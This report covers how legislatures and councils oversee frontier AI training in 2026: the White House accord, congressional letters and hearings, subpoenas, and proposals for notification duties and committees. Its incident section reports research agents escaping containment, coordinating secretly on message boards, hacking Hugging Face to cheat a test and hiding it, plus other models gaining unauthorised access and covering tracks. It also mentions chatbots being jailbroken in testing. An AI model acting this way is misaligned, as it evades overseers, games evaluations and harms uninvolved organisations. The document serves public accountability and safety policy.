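# Legislative and council oversight of frontier AI development under pressure to prevent harm

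## Who oversees frontier AI development, and why pressure to act grew in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Laws usually define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to make it. A legislature sets a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, and attaches legal duties to any model above it. Legislatures and councils have begun to ask how these companies work. A council here is a standing body of several members, elected or appointed, that decides or advises on AI development but is not a national or state legislature.

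Developers make a model in a training run, a computation that uses data to set the model's internal numbers, called weights. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In one common stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the computation adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some training runs lead to a product, while others produce research models that the company tests and uses internally but never releases.

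Much product regulation applies when goods reach the market, which can be too late for a frontier model. Thieves can copy a model's weights before its release. During reinforcement learning, the model runs programs on real computers, and a weakness in the barriers around those computers can give it access to outside systems. Developers also often loosen safeguards when testing for dangerous abilities, so that they can learn what a model can do. Legislators worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or user intended and people can no longer reliably direct or stop it.

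### What a legislature can do itself

In legislative oversight, a legislature monitors companies and the executive branch through inquiries, reports, hearings and votes. This is separate from lawmaking, in which the legislature sets duties, creates agencies and gives them powers and money. It also differs from supervision, in which a supervisor reads a company's technical files, tests its product, returns soon after to check whether faults have been fixed, and can order changes.

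Legislatures make law and question ministers themselves, but they can supervise a company only in part. A committee can write to a chief executive, hold a hearing and, in the United States, subpoena documents and testimony. It cannot follow a training run from week to week, and its disapproval does not oblige anyone to halt one. To have a run monitored or halted, the legislature has to give an agency or a court the power by statute, and then watch how that power is used.

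In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap from the company's side. They argue that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are separate, with no structure connecting them: companies build and decide, while outside evaluators can inspect and warn. They reserve the word "control" for people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt it in time to matter. A congressional hearing does not meet that standard, but it can produce evidence that a legislature later uses to create a power to stop development.

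### Who supervises training at the end of 2026

Developers mostly supervise their own training runs. Their staff decide which tests to run, which incidents count as serious and when work may resume, and board committees review those decisions.

No U.S. federal statute gives an agency general authority over the training of frontier models. In September the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report, found little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass the first such law. Federal agencies test some models by agreement with the developers. Because they depend on that agreement, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, had to ask OpenAI the same month to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to judge its models' risks, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on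 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Binding duties come from laws in California, New York and the European Union. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, a legal category that covers events such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model. New York has enacted a similar law. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones. All of these laws rely heavily on what developers write about themselves.

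To this the White House added a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The document fills one page. Each company undertakes to

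- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend);
- keep an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- engage an independent external auditor to assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems.

The controls apply during training as well as deployment, unlike many product rules. But the accord contains no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four measures sends them to an agency or to Congress. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times'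 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, but named none of them. The text allows for Congress to make the steps law later.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The accord came at the end of a summer in which an unreleased model broke into another company's computers. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

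In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, taking long series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI intended many of them to work alone and without internet access. During training, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. One of the resulting models was later responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

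A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, when it saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service, and the next day the company opened a security incident. Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders handling the July incident did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July the agents had a new board. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrative control of a research cluster.

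As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The test was a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief issued in September by the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, stresses that no human directed the individual steps. The panel adds that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Its brief draws on the two companies' disclosures and an outside investigation, so it cannot serve as an independent check on OpenAI's dates.

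Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, before anyone knew whose system was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after a team in the company first saw warning signs. OpenAI's account of those days mentions notifying Hugging Face and the public, but doesn't mention separately notifying legislators. The full technical report followed five weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

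Congress began to press for more in September. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September with 16 detailed questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley accused the company of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. OpenAI's own chronology partly supports this, since one team saw forbidden activity in May and testing resumed in July. But the outside investigation does not settle whether anyone with the authority to stop the tests understood what the agents were doing. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 took part in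 the attack. They looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Its legal implications depend on what caused it. The immediate lesson, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. If that were the only problem, ordinary security rules and better monitoring might be enough. The panel worries more that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody assigned,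 and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. In that case, a supervisor would have to examine the training itself, because isolating the test computers better would only delay the problem. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it concludes that having stopped these agents gives no assurance about more capable ones.

### Warnings from inside the industry

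OpenAI's disclosure sent other developers back to their own records. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In early August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a model under test had used fake accounts in attempted cyberattacks and then tried to cover its tracks, and Meta disclosed a breach of its own, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*

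Alarm about AI became a political issue in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a team that stress-tests alignment, put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for AI to be improved more slowly and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Musk agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, with reservations about the details. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules.

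Many people doubted the motives behind the calls for regulation. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with advocacy groups, which Coxon denied. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the appeals "naked political activism". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have always had an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do, and that OpenAI could gain from rules that put the big developers at the centre of oversight. These interests are a fair reason to read the companies' legislative proposals carefully and to discount their forecasts somewhat. They are a weak reason to doubt the breach, because the victim reported it before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

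### Competition, the president and the November elections

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that even if the leading companies all want to slow down, each can slow only itself, so a company that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. Companies also face financial pressure not to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Countries face the same problem, and Amodei accepts in his own essay that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

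Trump rejected the calls within two days. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* He had earlier favoured "kill switches" for dangerous systems, so his resistance is more to burdens on the industry than to all safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. The House had one working week left before it broke for the elections. Members had introduced bills on emergency powers and shutdown mechanisms in July, but none had become law by early December.

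In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. That mandate is less specific than it sounds, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which have stirred up local opposition in both parties. A voter who objects to a data centre being built nearby may have no view on how AI models are trained.

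Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Democratic majorities are too small to legislate on frontier AI without Republican help and, in practice, Trump's consent. The new committee chairs can investigate without either. From January they can call witnesses and issue subpoenas, and several have already promised to use those powers on AI companies.

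## How legislators find out what developers are training

Legislators can ask either the company or the government what the company is training. The company has the logs, the test results and the staff who ran the tests, but it can usually decline to make them available. Ministers and agencies have to account to the legislature, but they know only what developers have shown them and what their own testers have found.

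### Letters to companies

Any member of Congress can write to a company and set a deadline for answers, but the company has no legal duty to reply. It can answer some questions, skip others and send links to material it has already published. A member who dislikes the reply can complain in public or try to interest a committee chair, who has stronger powers.

OpenAI's correspondence with House members about the Hugging Face breach shows how much a company can leave out. On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in asking for the relevant logs and a fuller explanation, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. It referred the members to a conference presentation, its own blog post, the outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, and technical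 reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In a follow-up letter two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed questions that he considered unanswered, among them

- how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or test environments;
- whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests;
- how OpenAI had rated the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began;
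- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident;
- what prompt and scoring incentives it had given the models.

Several of these concern the training itself. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but by Casar's account it would not describe them or say how many there were. Anthropic, which received a similar letter about its own incidents, also answered in part and did not hand over its logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

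Casar wanted the logs made public, which made it easier for the companies to justify refusing, because raw logs of a hacking incident may contain working attack methods or a victim's data. A committee can address that objection by offering to keep material confidential. In a 2025 inquiry into chatbots, Senator Josh Hawley invited companies to discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*).

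Two senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent seven questions and asked for answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He also asked about GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released on 3 September, because safety researchers had warned that changes to its design could make misbehaviour harder to detect. Finally, he asked when the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

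Blumenthal had to rely on published sources for these questions. His footnotes cite METR's report, The New York Times, posts on X and a Hacker News thread. He wrote that the outside investigators had received data on a single week, whereas Casar gave their period as 26 June to 13 July.

Hawley had the advantage of chairing the investigating subcommittee. He asked for answers to his 16 questions, internal communications, and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its technical report, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans responded publicly to the Senate inquiries by saying that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties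 question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Neither OpenAI nor the two senators appear to have published written answers to the questions, so the letters are not known to have produced any information beyond the report that prompted them.

### Hearings and subpoenas

A committee chair calls a hearing, sets its subject and invites the witnesses. An invited witness can decline, and a company can choose which employee to send if the invitation does not name one. Witnesses who come face follow-up questions in public, and knowingly giving Congress false testimony is a crime. They can still say that they do not know, or promise to answer later in writing.

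Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators heard instead from outsiders, including Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Chris Painter, the president of METR. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter offered to tell them what evaluators had observed in AI systems. He said that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He urged companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what incidents have occurred.

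Painter was a well-informed witness, but METR knew about events inside OpenAI only through the access OpenAI had granted, and no one from the company was there to supply the missing details. Hawley spent much of the hearing arguing that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

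A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In Congress, committees issue subpoenas, and each committee's rules determine whether its chair can do so alone. If the recipient refuses, the committee and then the full chamber can vote to hold the recipient in contempt. The chamber can refer the case to federal prosecutors or ask a court to order compliance. Prosecutors work for the executive branch and have declined such cases before, and a court case can easily take longer than a training run.

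The threat of a subpoena can be enough to get developers to testify. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before New York's city council on 5 October. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said the first three companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, stayed away even after the city subpoenaed it. Testimony may still yield little information. Menin pressed the four witnesses on the chance of a catastrophe and concluded that none of their companies could put a number on it.

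Law enforcement agencies turned to subpoenas sooner than Congress did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, and the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. These investigators may obtain the documents that Casar and the senators wanted, but they are gathering evidence for possible legal cases, and legislators may wait a long time to learn what they have found.

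Democrats have promised to issue subpoenas starting in January. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that someone would have to "plant new forests" for all the paper, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Questions to ministers

Members of the British Parliament regularly question ministers, who answer for the government. Ministers must not knowingly mislead Parliament, but they can withhold information if they judge that releasing it would harm the public interest. A member who gets an evasive answer can ask again or raise the matter in a debate, but no court will order the minister to say more. AI companies take no part in these exchanges.

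On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the House of Lords what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. The government also had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. The transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026) contains no list of the models, no test results and no indication of whether testers had seen any model during training.

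Leong said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He promised to write to peers whose questions he had no time to answer, and to place a copy in the library.

When peers asked again on 26 January, the minister told them that the Institute's work with developers gave it "good insight into what is happening in development today", according to the record on Westminster Brief, but did not share any of it. One peer recalled that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months later, the peer said, the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law. The minister would not speculate about legislation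 in future sessions.

Peers learned a good deal about government policy from these answers but almost nothing about training at any company, partly because most of them asked about extinction risk or the missing legislation, which a minister can answer with a statement of policy. A question about which developers had let the Institute test a model before training ended would have been harder to deflect.

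### Statutory reports and closed briefings

A legislature can also pass a law that requires an agency or company to report at set times or after set events, so that legislators don't have to know what to ask. The wording of the law determines what the report must cover, what it may leave out and the penalty for not filing.

US military law shows how much the wording of a reporting requirement matters. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers operations to kill or capture particular people, but it only has to brief them quarterly on offensive cyber operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a quarterly summary need not reveal who authorised any one operation. A developer's periodic safety report could likewise describe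 its research programme accurately without mentioning a training run that had gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting in November, would expand incident reporting and add disclosures about AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues.

A closed briefing is quicker to arrange and depends more on goodwill. A legislator or a company proposes one, and the company decides what to disclose. The company can discuss an unrepaired security weakness that it could not safely describe in public. Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days of OpenAI's first disclosure (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, 2026). On 3 August the Republican chairman and the top Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a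 briefing on how its models had got past safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Without a public transcript, outside experts cannot check what the company told the members.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Nearly all the American inquiries of 2026 began after a company disclosed an incident. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) why legislators tend to work this way. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine agency decisions and complain, and step in when a complaint arrives.

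McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take a lot of time and mostly turn up conduct that no voter minds. With alarms, the people affected find the problems themselves, and they are grateful to the legislator who helps them. The argument concerned federal agencies, whose decisions usually affect somebody who will notice, such as a farmer who has been refused a payment.

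A training run may affect nobody outside the company until something escapes from it. Hugging Face detected a break-in to its systems but could not tell who was behind it. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics without permission in June, according to Australia's prime minister, but OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian report based on Associated Press coverage, describes that case. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents months after they had occurred, and that it classed two of them as "critical".

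Outsiders found some of the evidence themselves. Researchers discovered nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, as Blumenthal told Altman in his letter. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found signs of a crude, unsuccessful attack on a US Education Department website by agents it thought were probably OpenAI's. But the researchers could find these traces only because the agents had reached the public internet. If a model develops a dangerous ability but stays on the company's own computers, outsiders will find no such traces.

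Advocacy groups raise many of the alarms in other fields, but here they had no earlier warning than anyone else. Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for an immediate investigation on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI had announced its role. Lau and colleagues report that a new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to respond rapidly to AI failures by calling on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That could shorten the response, but it won't help Congress learn of problems that those contacts don't know about or won't discuss.

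Fire-alarm oversight also makes sense only when society can repair, or at least tolerate, the damage done before the alarm sounds. An agency can pay the farmer late, but it cannot recall stolen weights once thieves have copied them, and a severe loss of control might leave nobody able to undo it. Where harm is irreversible, one inspection that finds a problem in time may justify many that find nothing.

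Congress has shown that it can test released chatbots itself. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot at first showed its usual safety restrictions, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The testers needed no permission because they used the chatbots as customers do. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT months before, and that the company had since improved its safeguards. Customers have no access to a model in training, so inspecting one would require the company's consent or a legal right of entry, as well as inspectors who understood what they were looking at.

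### Telling legislators about secret operations

Legislatures face much the same difficulty with intelligence agencies. Outsiders rarely see the agencies' work, and publicizing it can do harm. Some legislatures have therefore given a few members a legal right to hear about it in private.

A U.S. statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, requires the president to report covert actions to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may at first tell only the "Gang of Eight": the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and top minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must inform the full committees later. Members can object and ask questions, but the president does not need their approval.

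Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, can require information from the intelligence agencies. It takes evidence in private and publishes reports after the prime minister has reviewed them for secrets. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can generally examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over.

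In a paper published in October, Malik and colleagues studied whether legislative bodies could oversee cyber weapons that act without a person approving each attack. They propose that a government notify a legislative body within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible and assessed whether the attack was proportionate.

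A comparison of six oversight bodies scored them on their legal access to secret material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings and authority over AI or cyber operations. Five of the six looked well equipped except in their ability to learn about an operation while it was in progress.

| Oversight body | Legal access to secret material | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|---|
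| US intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military cyber operations go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Ongoing operations are outside its normal remit |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions behind them |
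| German parliamentary control panel | Partly: the government must inform it but can refuse | Its remit omits the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | No | It has no right to secret operational briefings |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six bodies, the American pair of committees, could lawfully receive the notice today. They think the pattern reflects a bargain in which governments gave legislators access to secrets on condition that they did not second-guess live operations. The authors scored the bodies themselves and, as a check, had a language model score them in three separate runs. The model matched the authors' exact score in only 53 per cent of cases, but all three runs picked out the same single body. The count is slightly too strict on Britain, where the 2013 Act also lets the committee consider a live operation at the prime minister's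 request or on information that the agencies volunteer. A willing government could therefore send the notice, but the committee could not insist on it.

To deter empty or false notices, the proposal would let legislators privately question the technical staff who had reviewed the operation. The reasoning is that a false document is easy to write, whereas several people would struggle to keep up the same false story under repeated questioning. The paper presents this as an inference, and nobody has tested it. The paper also notes that such questioning resembles the patrols that McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid, but argues that the committee would have less to do because it would know from a dated notice when to look and at what.

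### Applying this to company training

The paper is about state weapons, and its main legal finding does not apply to private companies. OpenAI has no duty to tell Congress when it begins a training run, but no official secrecy agreement stops Congress from hearing about one. Lawmakers could create that duty without reopening the rules on intelligence.

Malik and colleagues worry that a government could avoid giving notice by never making the formal finding that triggers the duty, so they tie the duty to the decision to deploy. A law that required notice only once a developer judged its model dangerous would have the same weakness, because the developer could delay the judgement. The start of a training run above a compute threshold would be a harder trigger to avoid or dispute.

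Questioning technical staff would have suited the OpenAI case. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board, so they could have sent Congress an honest report that left it out. A private interview with the team that had seen the warning signs in May might have revealed it.

A Canadian minister can keep the parliamentary security committee from reviewing a live operation if the review would cause harm, but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. Legislators could let a developer withhold details of a security hole on the same terms until it has repaired the hole.

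The timing of weapons notices is harder to copy for AI training. A government authorises a weapon at a definite moment and knows what the weapon is meant to do. A notice on the first day of a training run can describe only the developer's plan, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents departed from the company's plan during training. Legislators would therefore need further notices during the run, triggered by test results or by signs that the model had got around its restrictions.

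Legislators would also need to decide who receives the notices. If only a handful of members could read them and none could discuss them, as with the Gang of Eight, those members would struggle to persuade colleagues to act. Splitting the notices among committees could leave each committee with an incomplete record. American cyber operations are already reported to either the intelligence or the defence committees, depending on the legal authority behind them, so neither set of committees gets a record of every deployment.

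## Which committees and which levels of government are in charge

Each chamber of the US Congress divides its work among standing committees, and its rules list the subjects each committee handles. This jurisdiction determines which committee receives a bill and which can most easily require a company to explain its actions. The committee's chair decides which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains.

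No standing committee is dedicated to AI model training. A Senate subcommittee on disaster management led the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a separate briefing. A committee with relevant knowledge can also be left out of interviews. In late November Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, protested that Chairman Crawford had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel about advanced chips reaching China. Himes argued that regular intelligence briefings made the committee "uniquely positioned" to ask about the chips (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

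### One draft and eight committees

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its four titles covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). If introduced as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because its provisions ranged from safety rules for the largest models to classroom curriculum and teacher training grants (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Each committee could have rewritten its own part, or held up the bill if the Speaker set no deadline.

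The draft was split up instead. Eleven bills carried most of the package, and the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it in July. That committee oversees almost the entire federal research enterprise, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, so it is familiar with research programmes and standards. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes communications and consumer protection law.

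Splitting the draft let the less disputed parts advance, but it separated the rules on training from the scholarships and workforce programmes that might have attracted votes. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts in time for a floor vote in December.

The FRONTIER Act fell behind that schedule. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face breach, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte was hoping for a first hearing in November, and none of the 11 other bills had reached the House floor. Lau and colleagues report that at the start of December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not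 agreed to the changes. The Associated Press found on 4 December that members still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

The choice of committee would still matter after the FRONTIER Act passed. Section 7 would require the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on independent verification organisations, the licensed outside bodies that would assess developers' safety measures. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, those reports would go to House Energy and Commerce and to Senate Commerce. The intelligence and homeland security committees, which deal with stolen weights and cyberattacks, are not listed as recipients.

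### Proposals for a single AI committee

Congress has tried looser forms of coordination. In 2023 and 2024 a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer held nine forums with more than 150 experts and then published a 30-page road map. Schumer said the Senate would rely on committees to take up the parts in their own fields rather than pursue one large package, according to KIOS's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024). A House task force led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published its own road map in December 2024. Neither effort made anyone responsible for turning its recommendations into law.

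Obernolte then proposed a House select committee. A select committee covers a particular subject and has only the powers that the chamber grants in the resolution creating it. Existing committees feared losing jurisdiction. Obernolte told Axios (2025) that bills could still go to two or three other committees, but the work needed "a nucleus to get it launched".

Senators took up the idea after the summer's incidents. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a select committee on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico followed on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that the new panel would "complement, not displace" the others. His letter did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction. In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar request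 to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers, that would leave lawmaking to the existing committees.

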